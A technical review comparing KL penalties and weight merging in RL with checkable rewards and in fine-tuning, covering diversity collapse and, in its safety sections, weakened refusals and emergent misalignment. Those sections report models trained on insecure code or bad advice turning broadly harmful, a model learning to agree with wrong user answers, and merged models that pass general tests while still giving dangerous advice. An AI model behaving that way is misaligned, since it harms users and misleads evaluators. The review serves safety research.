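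## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers: is the penalty needed?

When a program checks the answers, one of the main reasons for a KL penalty largely disappears. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the model within the range where the reward model is reliable. A program that compares a final number with the known solution is just as reliable on unusual answers, although incorrect code can still pass incomplete tests. The penalty could still help keep training stable, keep answers varied and protect abilities outside the training task. Forgetting is often milder in this kind of training than in SFT, because a model that learns from on-policy data tends to stay closer to its base.

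### The dispute over dropping it

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 using GRPO with a KL penalty. Yu and colleagues left out the penalty in *DAPO* (2025), as did Liu, Chen and colleagues in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a variant called Dr. GRPO. According to Dymetman's summary, they argued that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

Simple arithmetic supports them. If a model reasons for 10,000 tokens and diverges from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the KL for the whole answer is 100 nats. If the software sums over tokens, even β = 0.01 gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the entire reward for a correct answer. In theory, the divergence at the optimum is much smaller: at most log(1/p), where p is the reference's success rate, or 4.6 nats if it succeeds 1% of the time. But real training also makes changes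 that the reward does not require, and these add to the penalty.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) kept the penalty in *ProRL*, which trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual. They argue that the case for dropping it applies mainly to raw pretrained models, which have to change a great deal. Their model could already reason at length, and they found that the penalty helped keep training stable and the outputs varied. They also periodically replaced the reference with a newer copy of the model, so the penalty did not tie the model to its starting point for the whole run.

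Researchers still often leave the penalty out. Shah, Yang and colleagues trained their main mathematics models without it in *UpSkill* (2026), and d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026).

In one of those experiments, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on algebra problems with MaxRL, an algorithm that gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. Pass@8 rose from 0.23 to 0.37, then fell to zero less than a third of the way through training. At the end, none of 4,096 sampled answers was correct. This was a single run, but it shows that training without a penalty can destroy the skill it is supposed to teach. They tested the KL penalty only on a smaller model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the collapse.

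### Why the answers become less varied

If every correct answer gets a reward of 1, a model earns as much by always giving the same one as by giving many different ones. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) show in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* why training reduces variety even though the reward doesn't favour this. They analyse a simplified problem with several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, both GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, eventually settle on a single good answer.

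The cause is feedback from sampling. If one good answer happens to appear more often in an early batch, training makes it more likely, so it appears more often in later batches too. Rarer answers get fewer chances to regain probability. With 16 samples per question, a solution with a probability of 1% appears at least once only about 15% of the time.

A KL penalty counteracts this. In the same simplified problem, Dang and colleagues prove that penalised training keeps the good answers in their original proportions, as the formula for the optimum implies. The penalty therefore cannot make the model more varied than it was before training.

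For *UpSkill*, Shah and colleagues trained a small transformer to combine two digits into an expression equal to a third. After GRPO without a penalty, the collapse was so complete that pass@1 and pass@5 were both 0.793, meaning four extra attempts did not raise the success rate. A KL penalty discouraged this collapse.

Losing variety can also stop a model from learning. GRPO compares the answers within each batch, so it learns nothing from a batch of identical answers. When d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Python task, the answers in 98.5% of batches were all correct or all wrong. By the end, the model was writing the same program on all eight attempts at a problem.

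Pass@k detects only part of this loss. Dang and colleagues relate it to how unevenly a model's errors are spread across questions. For two attempts, the relation is exact:

average pass@2 = 1 − (mean error rate)² − variance of the error rate

The model in the earlier example first solves each of two questions 30% of the time, then learns to solve one always and the other never. Its mean error rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5, but the variance across questions rises from 0 to 0.25. Pass@2 therefore falls from 0.51 to 0.50, although average accuracy rises by 20 percentage points.

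The formula doesn't account for how many different solutions the model finds to the same question. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) measures this by having another model group correct answers by their approach. GRPO raised the pass@32 of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics from 60.3 to 65.1, while the measure of distinct approaches in 16 samples fell from 2.30 to 1.71. This drop may not matter to a developer who only wants one correct answer, but it matters more to one who wants alternatives to choose from or plans to train the model further.

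### Why a very small penalty is not enough

A very small β might seem ideal, because the theoretical optimum then approaches the filtered reference, which is always correct and keeps the base model's variety. Dymetman's toy model collapsed onto one answer instead, and the objective itself helps to explain why. For two models π and π′ with success rates μ and μ′,

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β · [KL(π′, π_ref) − KL(π, π_ref)]

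If β is small enough, even a tiny advantage in accuracy outweighs a large difference in divergence. In one of Dymetman's examples, a model is correct 93% of the time and gives three correct answers in the same proportions as the base. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. Their divergences from the base are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the less varied model scores higher on the objective once β is below about 0.064.

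A model that could represent the filtered reference exactly would beat both. But a language model generates one token at a time, and learning one correct sequence is much easier than reproducing all of them in the right proportions. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative argument, and it doesn't prove that large models must collapse.

The toy model's limits only partly explain its collapse. At small β, training ended at a total variation distance of 0.67 from the filtered reference, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The best model Dymetman found within the same limits was at 0.37. The penalised objective had led training away from the more varied models available within those limits.

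### Broad and narrow references

To measure variety without relying on another model's judgement, d'Aliberti and colleagues built tasks in which a program both checks an answer and identifies which solution it is. Their measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

diversity = 1 − Σ q²

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. Six equally common solutions give 0.83, and a single solution gives 0.

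They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with Dr. GRPO and tried six penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared these with their own method, replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training the model on all of them equally. The table shows two tasks. In PantryPlan, the model chooses ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits, and in MathIR, it solves algebra problems using different sequences of steps.

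| Task | Method | Pass@8 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | No penalty | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 |
| MathIR | No penalty | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.816 | 0.039 |

(The pass@8 scores without a penalty come from only two runs per task.)

On PantryPlan, the penalty greatly improved both scores compared with training without it. On MathIR, it cut pass@8 by more than half. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the reference model's solutions are. The model already had a diversity of 0.91 on PantryPlan before training, so keeping it close to that starting point preserved many solutions. Replay, by contrast, can preserve only solutions that the model finds during training.

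Breadth explains the diversity scores better than it explains the low pass@8 in MathIR, which probably also depends on the reference's success rate. At the theoretical optimum, β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28. In two invented examples, this would raise a success rate of 20% to 88%, but a rate of 0.1% to only 2.7%, for a pass@8 of about 20%. A low success rate before training could therefore help to explain the poor result in MathIR.

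A developer could therefore sample from the reference before choosing a penalty. If the reference already gives many correct solutions, a fairly strong penalty may work well. If the reference rarely succeeds, the penalty would have to be weaker, or the developer could use replay. In a third task, graph colouring, replay did better than any of the penalty strengths. All of these results come from a very small model, and larger ones may start with broader references.

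### Forward KL instead of reverse KL

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose using forward KL to preserve variety, because it penalizes a model more than reverse KL does for abandoning some of the reference's answers. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the reference. Questions that the reference mostly answers correctly go into a retention set, where the model trains only on the forward KL. On the remaining questions, the model trains by reinforcement learning without any penalty.

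Minimising the forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that the reference model wrote earlier. Li and colleagues keep only the correct answers. The reference model doesn't have to run during training, and the method closely resembles replay.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained to write database queries on Bird, a collection of questions about databases. The table also shows results on Spider, a second such collection, and on mathematics. The mathematics score is the average pass@k over six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

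| Method | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

Forward KL reduced the loss of pass@k on database queries but did not eliminate it. Reverse KL worked just as well on Bird but fell behind on tasks further from the training data, doing no better than GRPO without a penalty on Spider and worse than it on mathematics. A penalty on the training prompts can evidently preserve variety on the training task without protecting other abilities. But some of the mathematics benchmarks are small. The 23-point gap between forward and reverse KL on the 2024 AIME competition is only seven of the 30 problems.

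The comparison also changes both the direction of the KL and the questions it covers. The reverse KL applied to the whole training set, while the forward KL applied only to the retention set, the questions the reference could already answer. A further experiment suggests that this restriction is not what preserved variety. Li and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, first on the retention set and then on every question with a correct sample to learn from. Extending the penalty to the larger set raised pass@16 from 72.4 to 76.6 on Bird and from 84.1 to 90.3 on Spider, but single-answer accuracy on Bird fell from 62.8 to 57.4. The restriction mainly gave the model more freedom to learn.

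Pass@k can rise even without a penalty. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Math 7B on mathematics, its average pass@k rose from 65.4 to 67.7 without a penalty, 68.0 with reverse KL and 70.4 with forward KL. On Llama, all three averages fell below the base model's, though forward KL came within a point of it.

Dymetman's analysis gives a theoretical reason to use forward KL. A model's reverse KL from the filtered reference is infinite if the model gives wrong answers any probability, as standard language models do, so developers cannot train on it directly. The forward KL is finite, but minimizing it doesn't guarantee accuracy when the model cannot represent the filtered reference. In the toy example, the model with the lowest forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base. This may be why the method of Li and colleagues needs ordinary reinforcement learning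 on the harder questions.

### An ablation in image generation

*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives a clearer picture of what a penalty retains. It compares two public versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one trained with a KL penalty and one without. The developers of Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to image generation, trained and released both. The reward came from an object detector, which checked whether an image contained the requested objects, colours and arrangement. This reward is checkable, but less reliable than a test of a mathematical answer.

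The penalty barely affected average success on 553 prompts that neither version had seen in training, which rose from 51% to 91% with the penalty and 92% without it. But success fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts without the penalty, compared with one prompt with it. For "a white sandwich", the original model succeeded 28% of the time, the penalised version 84% and the unpenalised version 3%. Without the penalty, the images also took on the same pale background and nearly identical compositions.

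The penalty also preserved mistakes. When asked for "a purple bear", the original model draws a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear and rejects. The penalised version kept drawing toys, while the unpenalised one learned to draw the animal and succeeded every time. Ten prompts are under 2% of the test, and there is only one model of each kind, so the size of the difference could change with another training run. The change in style is harder to dismiss, and the average success rate did not show it.

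### Does merging still work?

RLVR leaves many weights almost unchanged. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared published models with their bases and counted the weights that had moved by less than 0.00001. These made up 47% to 86% of the weights in seven RLVR models, but 2% to 22% in five of six SFT models.

Wu and colleagues then averaged the weights of pairs of models that shared a base. Two 7-billion-parameter RLVR models scored an average of 76.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The merged model scored 63.0%, below the base model's 71.5%. Two SFT models averaged 58.5%, and merging them gave 71.9%.

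Wu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that RLVR finds a different shortcut in each run. In almost every layer, the weight changes of two RLVR models were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. Averaging halves each model's change and adds half of an unrelated one. In a two-dimensional projection of the networks' internal activations, the merged RLVR model also fell in an unstable region between the two models it was made from, while the merged SFT model stayed in a region that the SFT models shared.

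The contrast with SFT may be weaker than it appears from these scores. One of the SFT models had dropped to 45.5% on MATH, far below the base, so merging may have helped mainly by diluting the damage. On easier arithmetic problems, the merged SFT model clearly beat both parents and the base, but a pair of smaller SFT models got worse on MATH when merged. The published models also differed in their training data and algorithms, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

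Merging an RLVR model with its own base avoids the conflict that Wu and colleagues describe, because the base contributes no second change. If two models' changes are orthogonal and equally long, their average lies 0.71 of that length from each model, whereas the average of one model and its base (α = 0.5) lies half that length from the model. Wang and colleagues found that weights follow nearly straight paths during RLVR, which suggests that a merge with the base would resemble an earlier checkpoint. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* reports that the variety of approaches keeps declining as training continues, so the merged model should use somewhat more varied approaches than the fully trained one.

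Zhang and Liu merged the penalised image generator with its original model in this way. The generator was trained with LoRA, so scaling the added weights by α gives exactly the weighted average of the original and trained models. The table shows the results for prompts that specify one object's position relative to another.

| α | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
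| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Both measures change smoothly, with no sign of the failure that Wu and colleagues saw. But merging had no lost coverage to restore here, because reinforcement learning had raised pass@16 to its maximum. On four other skills, pass@16 barely changed at any α. Training had made the images for each prompt about a third less varied, so a measure of variety would have been more informative, but Zhang and Liu did not measure variety at intermediate values of α.

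No published experiment seems to compare this kind of merge with a KL penalty on the pass@k of a language model trained with checkable rewards. Theory suggests that their results would differ. Suppose the base model gives each of three correct answers 10% of the time, and unpenalised training has collapsed to 97%, 1% and 1%. Mixing the two models at α = 0.5, by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling, gives 68%, 7% and 7%. At the theoretical optimum, a penalised model with the same total accuracy would give each answer 27% of the time. Mixing only partly reverses the collapse that the penalty would have prevented. Pass@k on this question would be the same for both models, so a fair comparison would also have to count distinct solutions.

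Merging has restored pass@k before reinforcement learning starts. Dang and colleagues found that long SFT on mathematics improved pass@1 but eventually lowered pass@k. Averaging the final model equally with a checkpoint from the end of the first epoch recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. When they then ran GRPO, the merged model learned faster than either the final SFT model or an earlier checkpoint. Merging before GRPO could complement a KL penalty, which would then keep the model close to a more varied starting point.

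Another way to combine the two models is to use both while generating an answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses the reinforcement-learning model's choices at selected points and the base model's elsewhere. The combination scored 27.2% on pass@1, close to the trained model's 28.3%, and 72.5% on pass@256, above both the trained model (66.8%) and the base (68.3%). Much of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to depend on relatively few choices, which an ordinary merge cannot single out.

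## Keeping safety training intact

A KL penalty and merging can each preserve much of a model's safety training, but no published experiment seems to compare them directly. Most of the evidence for merging is about weakened refusals, where a fine-tuned model answers harmful requests it used to refuse. The best evidence for the penalty is about emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad data makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects.

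### Weakened refusals and emergent misalignment

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on ordinary conversations between patients and doctors. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no harmful answers to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a common safety test. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to 30% of them.

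Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always leave a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on five harmless datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before.

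Harmful training examples damage refusals far more reliably than harmless ones do. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to classify news articles. Its attack success rate on the HarmBench test, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, went from 7% to 8%. When 500 of the 5,000 training examples were unsafe, the rate rose to 95%.

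Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced this in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tried, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice also causes emergent misalignment in much smaller models.

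One explanation is that the network already contains a harmful persona, which narrow training activates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in the network's activations. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model produced broad misalignment. These directions overlap with the model's normal assistant behaviour, so removing them may have had other effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical, finding that emergent misalignment, and how easily further training reverses it, depend heavily on details such as the length of the training answers.

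### The penalty against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested defenses that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, with 5,400 training examples in each. The KL penalty, with λ = 0.1, compared the model with its original version on the same training data.

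They then asked 24 general questions and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They measured narrow misalignment the same way, using questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The "safety data" remedy adds selected harmless examples to the training data.

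| Dataset | Broad, no remedy | Broad, KL penalty | Broad, safety data | Narrow, no remedy | Narrow, KL penalty | Narrow, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The penalty reduced broad misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset, and narrow misalignment by 31% to 62%. Kaczér and colleagues count the reduction in narrow misalignment as a drawback, because they use the narrow behaviour to represent whatever the customer wants the model to learn. But a company that doesn't want its models to give bad medical advice would welcome that reduction too.

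The best λ varied between datasets. On code, λ = 0.03 was nearly ideal, with 0.5% broad and 50.2% narrow misalignment. On medical advice, the same setting only halved broad misalignment. Raising λ to 0.3 eliminated it but also reduced narrow misalignment to 6.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

It is a little surprising that a penalty on the training prompts worked so well, since similar penalties did little to prevent general forgetting in SFT. The persona explanation may account for this. If the same internal change produces both the bad medical advice and the broader harm, a penalty on medical prompts limits both. Coding ability has no such link to the medical answers, so the penalty would not protect it in the same way.

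To select the safety data, Kaczér and colleagues scored harmless examples by how much less probable they were under deliberately misaligned models than under the original. They removed refusals and added the highest-scoring examples, equal to 5% of the training data. Adding this data was the best remedy overall because it hardly affected how well the model learned the narrow task. But 11% to 15% of the resulting model's general answers were incoherent, compared with at most 2.3% under the KL penalty. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the penalty also left less broad misalignment than the added data did on three of the four datasets. Increasing the safety data to 50% brought broad misalignment below 1% on all four.

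### What the penalty costs

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the remedies interfere with harmless learning by inventing a task in which arithmetic operators change meaning. In one version, plus and times swap places, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Plain SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed operators. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0% to 1%, the same as before training. On ordinary arithmetic, the penalised model scored 48%, compared with 37% for plain SFT.

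At the theoretical optimum, a model trained with a penalty of this strength would learn much more. By the earlier formula for SFT, a token with a reference probability of one in a million should reach about 69% at λ = 0.1. Perhaps training stopped far short of the optimum, or the software gave the KL term more weight than it has in the formula. The Korean experiment by Han and colleagues had a similar problem at the same λ. Kaczér and colleagues do not report results on this task with weaker penalties, which might have allowed some learning.

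The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. This task is more realistic, but it may also require less change to the model, because the answers are passages copied from a given text and the original model can presumably copy text even in a language it knows poorly.

They also trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% at β = 0.1. Stronger penalties lowered the final accuracy further, to 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1. The last result is worse than the accuracy before training, which could not happen at the penalised optimum if the reward favours correct answers. These runs made only one pass through 1,000 problems, so the results reflect short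 training more than the penalty's theoretical limits.

The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and co-authors, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, which found that the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. The paper also found that broad misalignment takes smaller weight changes than narrow misalignment and is more stable. Ordinary training on the same data would therefore tend towards broad misalignment once the penalty is gone.

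### Choosing what the penalty measures

A penalty on separate examples of good behaviour might interfere less with the new task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on harmful medical advice and tried seven ways of keeping it aligned on other subjects. Each method could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A KL penalty on those examples gave the best trade-off between learning the medical behaviour and staying aligned elsewhere. Adding the examples to the training data was not enough to keep the model aligned on other subjects.

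This reverses the ranking of Kaczér and colleagues, whose safety data did better than their penalty. However, both studies changed more than the method. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the harmful training data and chose their safety examples carefully. Azarbal and colleagues took their examples from a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, and some of the preferred answers were still not very good. Training directly on such answers teaches the model their flaws, whereas a KL penalty uses them only as contexts for comparing the two models.

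The examples also have to resemble the behaviour at risk. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on greatest common divisor problems. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was right, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Examples of correcting users prevented this only when they were about divisors, not when they were about capital cities.

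Refusals pose a further problem for a penalty on the training data. Suppose an example contains a request for bomb-making instructions and an answer that begins to supply them. At each position, the software computes the reference model's predictions for the next token, given the request and the answer so far. The reference model might have refused at the start, but halfway through the instructions it may be most likely to continue them, so the penalty then does little to encourage a refusal.

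Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by also running the reference model on the answer without the request. They limited the penalty to 50 tokens typical of refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and gave the most typical ones more weight. The table shows attack success on HarmBench for the news classifier trained with 10% unsafe data. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Penalty | Attack success | News accuracy |
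|---|---|---|
| Forward KL over all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Only 50 refusal tokens | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| More weight on the most typical tokens | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Reference also run without the request | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Less of that correction later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Without a penalty, attack success was 95% and accuracy 89.9%. The correction to the reference helped more than the other changes combined. The ordinary KL penalty is harder to judge from this comparison because the table shows results for it at only one strength.

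### Merging with the safety-trained model

Farn and colleagues merged each fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. They fine-tuned with LoRA on harmless data for four tasks, using three random seeds, and chose α by the score on the new task's validation data. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with the fine-tuned model's result first in each cell and the merged model's second. HEx-PHI is a second set of harmful requests.

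| Task | Task score | AdvBench attack success | HEx-PHI attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 67.8 / 69.2 | 4.3% / 0.6% | 12.4% / 6.4% |
| Medical conversations | 57.1 / 57.4 | 30.1% / 0.3% | 38.9% / 4.1% |
| Code | 74.2 / 75.3 | 2.3% / 0.7% | 11.7% / 4.3% |
| Tool use | 89.9 / 92.7 | 0.8% / 0.8% | 3.5% / 2.4% |

Before fine-tuning, attack success was 0% on AdvBench and 1.2% on HEx-PHI. Merging recovered most of the lost safety on medical conversations and slightly improved the task score. It helped less with other models. For Qwen 2.5 7B trained on reasoning, merging lowered attack success on HEx-PHI from 17.9% to 12.3%, compared with 9.1% before fine-tuning. After training on tool use, merging raised it slightly, from 8.1% to 9.4%.

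These were fairly mild tests. Farn and colleagues used early checkpoints for their main results because those performed better. Early checkpoints have usually drifted less. They also used no harmful training data or jailbreaks. They compared merging with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting, but not with a KL penalty.

Their results show that choosing α by task score alone is risky. On medical conversations, spherical averaging left attack success on HEx-PHI at 24.3%, six times the figure for plain averaging. Since the two methods give almost the same model at the same α, the difference probably arose because validation happened to select different values of α. The task score was 57.9 with spherical averaging and 57.4 with plain averaging, so selecting α for a half-point gain may have raised attack success by 20 points.

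The other model in the merge has to be safety-trained. When Hu and colleagues merged assistants with their raw pretrained versions to improve calibration, the merged models scored lower on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, but their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

### Diluting emergent misalignment

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied whether merging can remove emergent misalignment. They took published LoRA adapters (sets of added weights) that had been trained on bad medical or financial advice and made Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B broadly misaligned. They averaged these with other adapters, not with the base model. Some of the other adapters had been trained on harmless tasks, and Zhou and Rodolà scaled those to the same size as the misaligned adapter.

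The table shows how much broad misalignment remained in the merged model. The figures are percentages of the original rate when the partner adapter was harmless, and of the weighted average of the two adapters' rates when the partner was also misaligned.

| Share of the misaligned adapter | Qwen, harmless partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
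| 0.9 | 78% | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 91% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 83% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 95% | 1% | 92% |

A merge of two misaligned adapters kept most of their broad misalignment, even though one adapter was trained on medical advice and the other on financial advice. Developers who merge several models to dilute their individual faults may therefore preserve a fault that the models share.

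With a harmless partner, the broad misalignment disappeared before the narrow harm. When the medical adapter for Qwen had a share of 0.6, the merged model kept 10% of the adapter's broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven mixing levels, the narrow behaviour survived significantly better than the broad behaviour in 22 of 28 cases, and the reverse never happened. Zhou and Rodolà warn that such a merge can look safer than it is, because the model passes a test of general questions but still gives dangerous medical advice.

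They attribute the difference to redundancy. When they kept a random 60% of an adapter's weight changes, 20% to 30% of the narrow behaviour survived, compared with at most about 10% of the broad behaviour, so the adapter seems to encode the narrow behaviour more redundantly.

These results probably apply to merging with the base too, but there is less evidence for that. Zhou and Rodolà mention that shrinking an adapter on its own, which amounts to merging with the base, gave results in the same direction. They did not test full fine-tuning, which also changes weights that an adapter leaves unchanged.

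### Does the penalty hide the harm too?

The KL penalty and dilution both removed more of the broad misalignment, which is the warning sign, than of the narrow misalignment. They therefore differ less than their critics suggest. Kaczér and colleagues criticise the penalty for suppressing the narrow behaviour, while Zhou and Rodolà warn that dilution leaves it in place. In the experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, the penalty left 8% to 10% of the broad misalignment and 38% to 69% of the narrow. In the medical example, dilution at a share of 0.6 left 10% of the broad and 37% of the narrow.

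The medical model trained with a KL penalty gave misaligned answers to only 1.6% of general questions but 35.8% of medical ones. A company that tested it only on general questions would probably approve it. Such a test would detect even less of the problem in the model trained with the selected safety data, because that data removed nearly all the broad misalignment and none of the narrow kind. Whichever remedy a company uses, it also has to test the model on the subject of the fine-tuning data.

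These percentages can't show which method is better, because the studies used different models, data and questions. Stronger settings of either method would also have removed more of the narrow behaviour. In the medical experiment, λ = 0.3 left 13% of it.

### What a direct comparison would have to measure

A fair test would apply both methods to the same safety-trained model and the same fine-tuning data, with several values of λ and α. The data would include both harmless examples and examples that cause emergent misalignment. Researchers would measure the new skill, refusals, broad misalignment and narrow harm at each setting, then compare the methods where the new skill is equally strong. They would also need to test the models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

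Plain fine-tuning with early stopping belongs in the comparison too. Schreiber and Goldstein examined seven runs in which fine-tuning on insecure code produced emergent misalignment. At the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

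Automatic judges can distort the results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered many harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many of these answers as unsafe. Merging could then appear to restore safety when it had only restored the ability to write sentences. They also found that different safety tests and judges could lead to different conclusions about the same models, so a comparison needs more than one test, more than one judge, and a separate measure of coherence.

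The test should also continue after the first round of fine-tuning, since customers often train a model again. Researchers could give each protected model the same additional training, without a penalty or another merge, and measure how quickly the harmful behaviour returns. Soligo and co-authors found that the penalty's protection can fade under such training. The studies by Farn and by Zhou and Rodolà do not show whether protection from merging would last longer.

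## What the methods cost to run, and how they are combined

Merging takes less compute than a KL penalty, mainly because developers can try a new α without training again. Within a single run, the penalty adds a modest amount of compute, which can be almost negligible in reinforcement learning. Developers can also combine the methods, for example by measuring the penalty against a model with averaged weights, or by merging a model trained with the penalty back towards its base.

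### The cost of one run

The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), take up 16 GB, and a frozen reference of the same size adds another 16 GB. Full fine-tuning with Adam commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, or 128 GB in total, so the reference adds about an eighth. If the developer trains only a LoRA adapter, the software can switch the adapter off to get the reference's predictions, which takes almost no extra memory.

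The reference model also has to process every batch. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so a normal training step takes about as much as three forward passes. The reference model adds a fourth, which increases the computation for SFT by about a third.

In SFT, the example answers never change, so the software can compute the reference's predictions once and reuse them for every λ. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, storing all the probabilities takes 256 GB per million tokens of text. Storing only the 76 highest at each position takes less than 0.5 GB and worked about as well in experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

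In reinforcement learning, the answers are always new, but generating them takes far longer than scoring them. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that generating the answers took 7.4 seconds on average, while updating the weights took 0.06 seconds. If a forward pass takes a third as long as an update, scoring the answers with the reference model would add only about 0.3% to the time each step takes.

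Merging adds no computation to training. Afterwards, an ordinary processor can read the base and fine-tuned weights from two 16 GB files and average them in minutes. Testing the merged models takes longer.

### Tuning and access

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training run takes 200 GPU-hours and a full set of tests takes 5. Training and testing with five values of β takes 1,025 GPU-hours, while training once and testing ten merged models takes 250. Merging loses this advantage when training takes as little compute as testing. If a small adapter trains in 5 GPU-hours, the five values of β take 50 GPU-hours and the ten merges take 55.

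| | KL penalty | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Extra memory during training | 16 GB, or almost none with an adapter | None |
| Extra work per batch | One forward pass | None |
| Trying another strength | A new run and a test | A new average and a test |
| When to decide | Before training | Before or after training |
| What the developer needs | Control of training and the reference's probabilities | Both sets of weights |

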